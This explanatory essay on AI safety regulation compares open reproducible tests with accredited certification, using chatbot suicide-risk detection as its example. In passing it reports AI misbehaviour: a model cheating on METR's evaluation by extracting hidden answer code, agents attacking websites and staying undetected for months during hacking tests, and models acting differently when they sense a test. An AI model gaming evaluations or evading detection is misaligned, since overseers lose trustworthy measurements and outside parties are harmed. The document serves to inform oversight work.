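# Open Reproducible Tests or Accredited Certification for AI Safety Claims

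## What a regulator has to decide when it accepts a safety test

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement that the system will not cause a particular harm, or that it will behave properly when harm is close. The claim usually comes from the developer, the company that builds the system and seeks approval for it (US medical regulators call this company the sponsor). A regulator ruling on the claim needs a test to support it, and there are three broad ways to arrange one. In open reproducible testing, the developer runs a test with public methods, questions and scoring rules, so that others can rerun it and compare results. In accredited certification, the developer pays an officially recognised outside body to examine the system and issue a formal statement that it meets a requirement. In the third arrangement, the methods stay public and an independent party tests or judges only selected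 claims, often with questions the developer has never seen.

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its chatbot recognises users at risk of suicide. A public test for something close to this claim already exists. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) studies VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental-health company Spring Health, whose staff wrote the paper. One language model (the kind of AI program behind chatbots) plays a user, the chatbot under test replies, and another language model grades the transcript. The paper cites OpenAI's report that roughly 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users indicate a suicide plan or intent in their conversations. It also warns against misusing VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification.

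Someone has to settle what the claim means before any score can support it. Spotting risk and responding well to it are different abilities. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. VERA-MH has separate ratings for detecting possible risk, confirming it with a direct question, guiding the user to human care, holding a supportive conversation and keeping to the limits of an AI. A later paper on the test, *VERA-MH* (2026), cautions against using the detection rating on its own as a marker of detection accuracy. A developer that quotes only that rating has not yet supported even the narrow claim that its chatbot detects risk, and most people who hear "recognises users at risk" will assume that those users also get help.

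### Five jobs inside one test

Someone has to write the method, hold the test items, run the system, score the answers and decide whether the result is good enough. One organisation can do all five jobs. The three arrangements differ mainly in how they divide them.

Writing the method requires judgment about what to measure and how to draft the scoring rubric, the written rules a person or program uses to grade each answer. The clinical panel behind *K-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots in high-risk mental-health conversations, first asked what a useful test should measure and decided not to limit it to crisis detection. If a method is too narrow, even an accurate result can mislead. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, and so cannot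 show that the pot is electrically safe.

The items are the prompts, cases or tasks given to the system, and together they form the test corpus. For VERA-MH, clinicians wrote ten profiles of simulated users who differ in suicide risk and in how open they are about it. If the items are public, outsiders can check them, but a developer can also train or tune its system on them, deliberately or by accident, which is called contamination. A developer can also test repeatedly on the same items and use each result to guide the next change to the system, which is called adaptive reuse. The standard remedy is a sequestered test set, which a third party keeps from the developer and uses only for evaluation. Building and guarding such a set takes some care.

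The conditions under which a system is tested matter. Bentley and colleagues generated 90 conversations with three chatbots, capping each at 20 turns or 4,000 words, and their clinicians gave mixed ratings of how realistic the simulated users were. Test conditions were also at issue in a dispute from October 2026. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and found that linked parents received no alerts when testers discussed suicidal thoughts on new accounts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. OpenAI replied that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, according to Khaama Press' *ChatGPT for Teens Rated “Unacceptable Risk” by Watchdog*.

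Scoring calls for judgment too, even with a detailed rubric. In the VERA-MH study, three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The automatic grader's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test built on adolescent mental-health conversations, agreement among three clinicians was only 0.55, and all three chose different categories on 46 of 658 ratings. These figures show that a developer's score depends partly on who grades, but they do not show that one group of clinicians was better, because the rubrics and conversations differed. Even graders who agree perfectly may be applying a rubric that misses something important.

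Someone then has to set the pass mark. Common Sense Media chose 95% and reported that ChatGPT fell below it on three of the five severe harms it treats as "Red Lines". Another tester could defend a different number. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an aim of deciding in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, so that nobody sets the threshold after seeing the score.

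The table shows who usually does each job. Independent adjudication, in the last column, means that a party with no stake in the result judges a claim, case or score that is in doubt.

| Job | Open reproducible testing | Accredited certification | Open methods with independent adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the method | Researchers, a standards body or the developer, who publish it in full | A standards body or the owner of the certification scheme | Researchers, a standards body or the developer, who publish it in full |
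| Holding the items | Nobody in particular: the corpus is public | The certifier or its test laboratory | The public for most claims; an independent party for the selected ones |
| Running the system | The developer; outsiders can rerun the test | The certifier, a laboratory, or the developer under the certifier's review | The developer; an independent party for the selected claims |
| Scoring the answers | The developer, with a public rubric; outsiders can rescore | The certifier or laboratory | The developer, with a public rubric; adjudicators for selected or doubtful scores |
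| Deciding what is good enough | The regulator, from public results | The certifier, whose certificate the regulator accepts | The regulator, with the adjudicators' findings in hand |

Real schemes mix features from these columns. For example, certification can rely on a manufacturer's in-house test results. The largest difference is in the bottom row. Under certification, an outside body concludes that the system meets the requirement. The regulator still has to use its own judgment, but it does so earlier, when it chooses which bodies' certificates to accept and what to require, such as how a chatbot must respond to a suicidal user.

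### Evaluating a model, auditing a company, certifying a product

People use these words loosely, even in official documents. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document on AI safety. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes the document's pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as if the two were interchangeable.

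Evaluating a model means measuring what it does, such as how well it writes malicious code or how it answers someone who mentions an overdose. This produces a finding even if nobody has set a requirement beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside checks on the companies that build the most capable models, also uses "evaluation" for measuring organisations, and uses "verification" only for confirming that a specific claim is true.

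An audit needs requirements that exist before it starts. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines an audit as a process of obtaining information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. The thing audited can be a product, but in AI it is often the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a qualified party that examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor might establish, without asking the chatbot any questions, that its developer investigates every complaint about a missed suicide risk.

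Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product or organisation meets a stated requirement. ISO/IEC divide the process into steps. Testing, inspection or audit produces information, a reviewer considers whether that information is adequate, and someone decides whether it demonstrates that the requirement is met. No one issues the statement, called an attestation, until these steps are complete. A developer's attestation about its own product is called a declaration. Conformity assessment covers any procedure, by the developer or a third party, that shows a requirement is met. A test report is therefore evidence for a certificate and cannot replace one, as Carnahan and Phelps stress.

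The labels also depend on who controls the work. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a consultant whom the developer hires and controls counts as the developer, even if the consultant's name is on the report. Regulators count as a "second party", the group with a user's interest in the product, and the vocabulary has no term for a second party's attestation. Strictly speaking, then, a regulator's own approval is not certification, although Carnahan and Phelps describe US government "certification programs".

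A product certificate covers a product, while a management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its affairs. *What is certification?* (2021), published by the IAF, a former international forum for accreditation, notes that people most often associate certification with management standards such as ISO 9001. A developer could hold a management-system certificate and still sell a chatbot that fails to recognise that a user is suicidal. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to check.

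Certification applies to a chatbot or its maker, while an accreditation body attests that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in specific tasks. In EU law, a notified body is a certifier that a member state designates to carry out legally required assessments. Proposals for AI would add independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses or recognises to check developers against set standards.

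Much of what researchers call an AI audit meets few of these conditions. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that deal with auditing how the parts of an AI system work with one another and with their surroundings. They drew three requirements for a proper audit from established practice in fields such as aerospace: an independent external auditor, a systematic process under a standard or certification framework, and evidence at the level of the whole system. Their selection criteria more or less guaranteed that the documents would meet the third. Fewer than 5% of the documents (at most two) referred to an established standard or certification, fewer than half used the word "auditor", and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. The reviewers counted more than 28 auditing approaches and 33 different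 qualities to be assessed, and concluded that this work resembles evaluation more than formal audit.

The review by Davis and colleagues covers academic research better than certification practice. They searched six academic databases in November 2024 and left out ISO and IEEE standards. About two-thirds of the documents they reviewed propose or conceptualise an audit without carrying out an existing method. Working certifiers may well be more consistent, but a regulator that receives a document headed "audit" cannot tell from the heading whether anyone applied a standard or whether the auditor came from outside the company.

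### What the regulator weighs

A regulator choosing among the arrangements has four things to weigh. Assurance is justified confidence that the safety claim is true. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim and Lai, 2026) uses the word for a third-party process distinct from auditing. Cost is everything the developer or the public spends on testing, from expert graders to computing time. Time to market is the delay between finishing a system and being able to sell it lawfully. Market concentration is how far a few firms hold the market, and a regulator has to watch for it among certifiers as well as developers.

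*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance and explains that the higher levels will tend to be slower and more expensive because auditors assume less and check more claims directly, eventually aiming to rule out deception as well as error. For the suicide-risk claim, a higher level could mean fresh cases, more clinicians per transcript and access to the developer's own records of failures.

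The expense then affects competition. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, accepts that required independent evaluations provide a check on false claims, but lists a lack of standards and the costs, particularly to smaller businesses, among the arguments against them. A company with many millions of users can spread a fixed testing bill across them, but a start-up with one product cannot, and some start-ups will leave the market or never enter it. Demanding accreditation can similarly reduce the number of certifiers. Those that pass should be better, but developers may face queues and higher prices. Lax accreditation shortens the queues but lets developers shop around for a lenient certifier.

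Open testing looks attractive on three of the four counts, since a developer can run a public test quickly and cheaply without going through a gatekeeper. It provides weaker assurance to the extent that developers tune their systems to the published items. Hiding some of the items requires an outside party, which brings back some of the cost and delay.

Delay can itself reduce assurance, because developers keep changing their systems. A certificate that took a year to earn may describe a chatbot that is no longer available. Assessments can be repeated to keep a certificate valid, which ISO/IEC's vocabulary calls surveillance, but this means paying again. The assurance any tester can offer may also be limited for now. In an early assessment, made before its name changed in February 2025, the AI Security Institute judged the science too young for independent evaluations to serve as certification,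 in the sense of confident assurance that a system is safe.

How much assurance is enough depends on the potential harm. Carnahan and Phelps explain that World Trade Organization rules bar members from applying conformity assessment more strictly than they need for adequate confidence, given the risks if a product fails to conform. They add that a developer's own declaration is generally used where the consequences of failure are low, suitable penalties exist, or bad products can be removed from the market. For the suicide-risk claim, this guidance supports two different answers. A missed warning can cost a life, which is a reason to require an outside check. But a developer that hosts its own chatbot can correct or withdraw it without a recall, which is a reason to accept the developer's declaration and hold it to account afterwards.

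## The case for open tests that developers run and anyone can repeat

A developer's declaration is more credible when other people can repeat the test behind it. With an open test, the developer gives the regulator its score and everything needed to reproduce it, and does not have to wait for or pay a certifier. Small firms gain most, because a start-up can run the same test as OpenAI on the same day. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, suggested that automated benchmarks (standard tests that a computer runs and scores) may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

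Publishing a test also lets outsiders find its mistakes. Researchers at Princeton University found grading errors in τ-bench, a public test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) in customer service. An agent that was confident and right could lose marks for overconfidence because the answer key was wrong. When the researchers kept only tasks without known errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures, they reported in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). If a certifier's private test had similar errors, a developer whose product failed would struggle to prove that the test was wrong.

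Open tests let the regulator check a developer's claims itself. It can rerun the test, change one condition, or try the version now on sale instead of the one the developer submitted. It does not need to do this for every product. If it reruns a few tests without warning and penalises companies whose results it cannot reproduce, other companies have a reason to report honestly.

Several groups have pressed for reproducible evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU. Civil rights groups commended NIST's efforts to make AI evaluations more valid and reproducible in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts openly available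 models and datasets, praised NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods in a fast-changing field. Not all of this is support for letting developers test themselves. The network wrote its guide for third-party evaluators, and the Princeton researchers cite aircraft certification as an example for AI to follow.

### Declarations, toolkits and drafts

US medical device regulation already relies partly on manufacturers' own declarations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of technical standards it recognises, on matters such as electrical safety and sterilisation. A manufacturer can test its device against one of them and submit a declaration of conformity, which reduces the test data it has to send. The FDA can still ask for the data behind the declaration, and federal law prohibits false declarations.

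The declaration covers only what the standard covers. Most medical imaging software, for example, also has to be as safe and effective as a device already lawfully on the market. If the software helps clinicians read scans, the FDA generally expects a study of clinicians using it. The precedent therefore supports having the developer vouch for what a settled standard can measure and the regulator examine the rest.

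The FDA also publishes a catalogue of regulatory science tools, including software, datasets, test objects and methods, which any manufacturer can use. One program, iMRMC, analyses studies in which several clinicians read the same cases. The tools do not replace recognised standards, but a small company that uses them does not have to invent a method and defend it to reviewers.

AI developers have similar tools. Inspect, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute, sends test items to a model, handles errors and records the results. Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework that companies can apply to their own systems, and the foundation that maintains it also offers Moonshot, a program for testing language models. The International Network notes that Inspect and Moonshot come with many public benchmarks installed. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, offers a starter kit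 for companies testing applications built on language models.

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's list of recognised standards. NIST's January draft, AI 800-2, covers choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. Its statistical companion, AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), followed in February and sets out statistical models for estimating the uncertainty in a score, illustrated with results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, describes a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments for their own purposes. A custom assessment may suit the organisation better, but it makes companies harder to compare. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published in November, covers uplift, the extra ability a system gives its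 user.

These are drafts and guidance for evaluators, so a company cannot declare conformity to them the way a device manufacturer declares conformity to an electrical standard. However, NIST (2025) released an outline for a separate document on AI testing, which it planned to submit to a private-sector standards body as a proposal for a voluntary consensus standard.

### A reproducible test, step by step

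The International Network's guide describes most of what a developer would need to decide and publish when testing whether its chatbot recognises users at risk of suicide. However, the guide covers automated tests of what a model can do, not tests of safeguards or of how a model tends to behave, so the developer would be applying the procedure to a harder task than the guide covers.

The developer begins with the corpus and its version number. The International Network recommends a numbering scheme like the one programmers use, in which version 1.0.0 becomes 2.0.0 after a major redesign, 1.1.0 after an addition and 1.0.1 after a bug fix. If clinicians rewrite two of the simulated users, scores from before and after the change come from different tests. Evaluators who adjust their prompts and settings should do so on separate items. As a starting point, the network suggests using a handful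 of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score alone.

The developer then identifies the system exactly. A brand name is not enough, because companies update chatbots without renaming them, and because hosting providers can run the same model with materially different abilities, for example by compressing it or limiting how much text it can take in. The record needs the model version, the provider and whether the safeguards were on. It also needs settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it replies. Somebody also has to keep that version available so that others can rerun the test.

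The surrounding software, or harness, passes messages to the model and determines what it can remember and which tools it can use. The developer publishes this code and identifies the exact version. For a safety claim, the harness should resemble the product people will use, including any standing instructions the developer gives the chatbot.

Next the developer sets the number of trials. A model's answers vary from run to run, even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. A replication therefore succeeds if its score falls within the range that chance allows, since an exact match is too much to expect. The Princeton researchers drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, ran each task five times, and found that the same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. By repeating its tests, our developer could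 learn whether its chatbot always misses the same kind of user, which it may be able to fix, or a different kind each time.

The rubric has to specify how to score repeated conversations with the same simulated user. If the chatbot responds properly in four of five, it passes if the majority decides, scores 80% if the results are averaged, and fails if the worst conversation counts. The developer should choose the rule before it sees the results, and for a suicide-risk claim there is a good argument for counting the worst conversation. The rubric also has to name the grader. If the grader is a language model, the developer publishes its version and instructions, along with evidence that it agrees with human graders on a representative sample.

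Finally, the developer keeps every transcript and grading record, and reports its score with a measure of uncertainty. Transcripts can reveal problems that don't show up in a score. In the customer-service test, the Princeton researchers found from the transcripts that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

Some test transcripts are too dangerous to publish, so only approved people can repeat those tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes a test of attempts to get round a model's safeguards, warns that releasing the exact prompts can help attackers and contaminate later models. It recommends publishing aggregate results and giving the details only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

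### What a clean run supports

A test run with no failures is easy to overstate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a statistician rules out every value of p for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the highest failure rate still compatible with the result is about 3/n.

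If a system passes all 3,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. With 30 trials and no failures, the limit is about 10%. A single failure raises the limit to roughly 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the developer would then need about 4,700 trials to support "under 0.1%". The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above 0.1% would pass all 3,000 trials less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

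Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how many people use the system. If each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly figure had one conversation about suicide a week, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,200 failures a week.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. VERA-MH has ten simulated users, so 3,000 conversations would mean 300 with each. If the chatbot's success depended entirely on which user it met, the developer would have ten pieces of evidence instead of 3,000, and ten passes would only support the claim that the failure rate is under 26%. Real results will usually fall between these extremes, but adding new simulated users will generally teach the developer more than repeating the old ones.

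Even with perfect independence, the result applies only to cases like those tested. If the corpus contains no teenagers, 3,000 clean conversations provide no evidence about teenagers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to make sure evaluation results mean much outside the specific settings tested. The International Network also raises the problem that a model may behave differently when something in the conversation suggests a test.

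### Same system, different result

Two honest testers can follow the same published method and still report very different scores if it leaves an important choice open, such as which harness to use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and goals for itself. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported two scores for OpenAI's model on the same games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

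The difference in reasoning effort between the two runs does not explain the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7% with the adapter.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to test models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to show what a model can do with the features its own provider designed. OpenAI had already complained about the Standard conditions. Its staff reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. They found the cause of the lower score by studying the model's attempts and rebuilding the harness. Open methods make this sort of outside criticism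 possible, although here the critic was the company whose score went up.

Open tests can be expensive to run. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 runs of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 for each combination of harness and reasoning effort. Tests that use short chatbot conversations should cost far less, but a start-up could not easily afford to repeat a long test of an agent.

Scoring rules can matter more than the harness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating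 as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard rule was in place beforehand, which is better than choosing one after seeing the scores, but the rule could not make the test reliable when the model kept finding ways around it. METR published all three results, so readers can at least see how much the figure depends on the rule.

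Graders are another source of disagreement. Few developers could pay clinicians to read 3,000 conversations, so most large tests will need a model to do the grading, and the 2026 evidence on model graders is mixed at best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked them against 6,442 human-verified samples from tests in which attackers try to make a model misbehave. On average the graders did only slightly better than a coin flip, and they substantially overestimated how often the attacks succeeded. In *MUSE* (2026), two OpenAI models graded the same 190 replies and agreed on 83.7% of them. One marked 12.1% of the replies as complying with the harmful request, and the other marked 4.7%.

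*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) helps to explain such gaps. It compares eight graders on the same 1,040 responses from two models under attack, and their success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 responses, most of them clear refusals or failures. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that humans had labelled as successful attacks, so disagreement was most common on the successful attacks.

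The pass mark also affected the results. On one set of grades from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if a 3 was enough and 1.3% if only the top grade counted. Changing the cutoff barely affected the results from a different grader, which used a scale from 0 to 10, because most of its scores were at the two ends.

A believable total can also hide bad grading. In that study, OpenAI's Moderation tool found only 13 of the 48 successes that humans had labelled, and it flagged 45 responses that they had not. Its total of 58 successes, or 5.6%, was close to the human figure of 4.6%. An outsider who saw only the totals would miss these errors, which is a strong reason to publish the result for every item.

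A grader that misses failures also weakens the 3/n rule. If it catches only a share s of them, a run with no recorded failures supports a limit of 3/(n × s). The HarmBench classifier, another of the eight graders, missed 21 of the 48 successes. If it missed the same share of a chatbot's failures, 3,000 trials with no recorded failures would support a limit of 0.18% instead of 0.1%.

Model graders can work well in some settings. VERA-MH's grader, which used a detailed rubric for one kind of conversation, agreed well with a consensus of clinicians. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that model graders were more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. A developer therefore has to validate its grader for each kind of claim, because a good result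 on violent content would give a regulator little evidence about the grader's reliability on financial advice.

### Selective reporting

Open testing lets developers decide which results to publish, and they prefer good ones. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9% and does not mention 62.7%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW reported that people widely compared that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison without that caveat.

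Developers can also choose what to test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, criticises reporting results only for models with safeguards. Those results may understate how dangerous a model is once someone gets past the safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses the incentive to report selectively in model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. It suggests remedies including third-party audits and benchmarks run by the wider community, both of which depend on people outside the company.

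Selective reporting is especially misleading when a safety claim rests on a test run with no failures. A chatbot that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials in a row. If its developer ran the whole test 14 times and published only the best result, it would have a better than even chance of a run with no failures to show the regulator.

The usual reply is that preregistration and full logs limit the problem. With preregistration, the developer would file the corpus version, harness, number of trials, grader and pass mark with the regulator before collecting any results, so any later change would be visible. Full logs let outsiders rescore the answers under a different rule, as METR did with its own data. Together, these measures remove most of the developer's freedom to adjust the analysis of a declared run.

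They do much less about undeclared runs. A developer can run the test in private first, and a plan filed after a successful private run looks the same as one filed before any testing. The supporting infrastructure is also incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for presenting published evaluation results in a common format, leaves links to preregistration and audit records for future work, once systems for these exist. It also omits results that nobody has contributed or collected.

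An outside tester does not automatically solve this. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions as a result. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

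The regulator's power to rerun the test guards better against luck and cherry-picking. The chatbot that passed cleanly on its fourteenth attempt has only a 5% chance of doing so again when the regulator reruns the test. But a system that has learned the published items will pass the rerun too. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with NIST's AI centre, made this point to FedScoop when he argued that governments need their own tests.

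## The case for certification by accredited bodies

The strongest argument for certification is that some of the evidence about a system's safety is confidential, and somebody independent has to look at it. For example, a developer that runs a safety test 14 times and files only the best result still has the transcripts from the other 13 runs. A regulator will not find them by rerunning the published test, but an outside assessor who can read the developer's records might. Accreditation gives the regulator a reason to trust the assessor.

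Developers have reasons to want their systems to pass safety tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes companies that compete on capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release, and it describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. These incentives can affect results even when everyone is honest. A team that expects its chatbot to handle suicidal users well will probably look harder for grading errors when the chatbot fails than when it passes.

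Buyers cannot easily check safety claims themselves. A school can try out a chatbot before paying for it, but it can't see how the developer trained the model or how many complaints about missed warnings are on file. Careless companies can therefore make the same claims as careful ones at lower cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that credible audits would let customers tell them apart. There is some evidence that customers want this, though it comes from the British Standards Institution (BSI), which sells assessments. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

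A published test also covers only the system it is run on, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened inside developers' own evaluations. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* reported that AI agents attacked business and government websites while companies were testing their ability to hack. Some agents worked undetected for months to break into other companies, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). A regulator could not have learned about either by rerunning a public benchmark on the released product.

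*Frontier AI Auditing* calls it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company by one part of it. A developer's main chatbot might pass a test while a version customised for one client runs with weaker safeguards. The developer might also relax a filter after the test or send some users to a cheaper model. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may comply when another program breaks the request into small steps. A company might also protect its public service well but fail to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so a thief could run the model without safeguards. An assessor has to see the company's internal systems and decisions to catch most of these problems.

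There is already some evidence that outsiders with special access find safety problems. Testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found some that developers fixed before release. However, both are government bodies, so this supports independent access more than it supports private certifiers. A regulator could also hire its own inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* responds that governments should not have to supply all the expertise and capacity themselves, and notes that a body outside the civil service can pay higher salaries.

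### From a standard to a certificate

Certification begins with a standard that sets requirements. For the suicide-risk claim, the standard might require a chatbot to ask directly about suicidal intent and guide the user to human help, and it might specify a test and a pass mark. Without a standard, a certifier can give an opinion on the chatbot but cannot certify it.

An accreditation body checks the organisations that do the assessing. Many countries have one national body, such as the Dutch Accreditation Council. The body examines an applicant's staff, methods and records, observes its work, and accredits it for a defined scope, such as particular tests or a particular standard. A laboratory accredited only for electrical safety testing is therefore not accredited to test chatbots.

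ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories, requires competent staff, valid methods, impartiality and an estimate of the uncertainty in each measurement. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, the person who evaluated a product cannot decide whether to certify it, and the certifier cannot have designed the product or advised its maker on it. These rules address conflicts of interest inside the certifier, but they do less about the conflict that arises because the developer is usually the certifier's customer.

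The developer then applies for certification. For a product, the certifier collects test results and technical documents, and it may inspect how the company makes and updates the product. If the evidence shows that the product meets the standard, the certifier issues a certificate that names the product, the standard and the scope. It then carries out surveillance by repeating tests or inspections while the certificate is in force. If the product stops conforming, the certifier can suspend, narrow or withdraw the certificate.

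The accreditation body can in turn withdraw the certifier's accreditation, a power that separates accredited certification from paying a consultant. A certifier that passes a dangerous chatbot risks losing the status its other business depends on, although that threat works only if the accreditation body notices and is willing to act.

Most of the system needed for accredited certification exists for companies that work with AI, but much less of it exists for AI products. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments and responsibilities through which an organisation governs its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those systems, including the AI knowledge their auditors need. Management-system certificates like these generally last three years, with a surveillance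 audit at least once a year, and cover the company but not its products, such as a chatbot.

US medical device regulation offers a useful intermediate model. Under its Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA), the Food and Drug Administration recognises accreditation bodies, which assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025 and the agency's own specifications. The agency then grants ASCA accreditation to laboratories for listed tests of electrical safety and biocompatibility (whether a device's materials harm the body). A manufacturer that uses one of these laboratories can submit a declaration of conformity with a summary of the results, and the agency will generally not ask for the full test report.

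The agency still decides whether the device can go on sale, and the laboratory issues no certificate of safety. Accreditation here only makes the test result more believable. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by accrediting laboratories to run a public test such as VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test described earlier, and keeping the final judgment for itself. This would help with sloppy testing, but finding out what the developer had tried in private before going to the laboratory would require deeper access.

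### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed proposal for that access. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, led the work. The proposal covers companies that keep their model weights private and whose models are no more than a year behind the best available. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could still miss |
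|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; anything the company deliberately hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal safety documents, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in records nobody sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
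| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that even well-funded inspectors do not know about |

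The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for selective reporting. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's evaluations to check that it conducted them as described. They also read records of earlier incidents, ask staff how the company actually makes decisions, and use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one customers get. For the suicide-risk claim, these checks could reveal the 13 unreported runs if the developer kept the logs and the auditors sampled the right ones.

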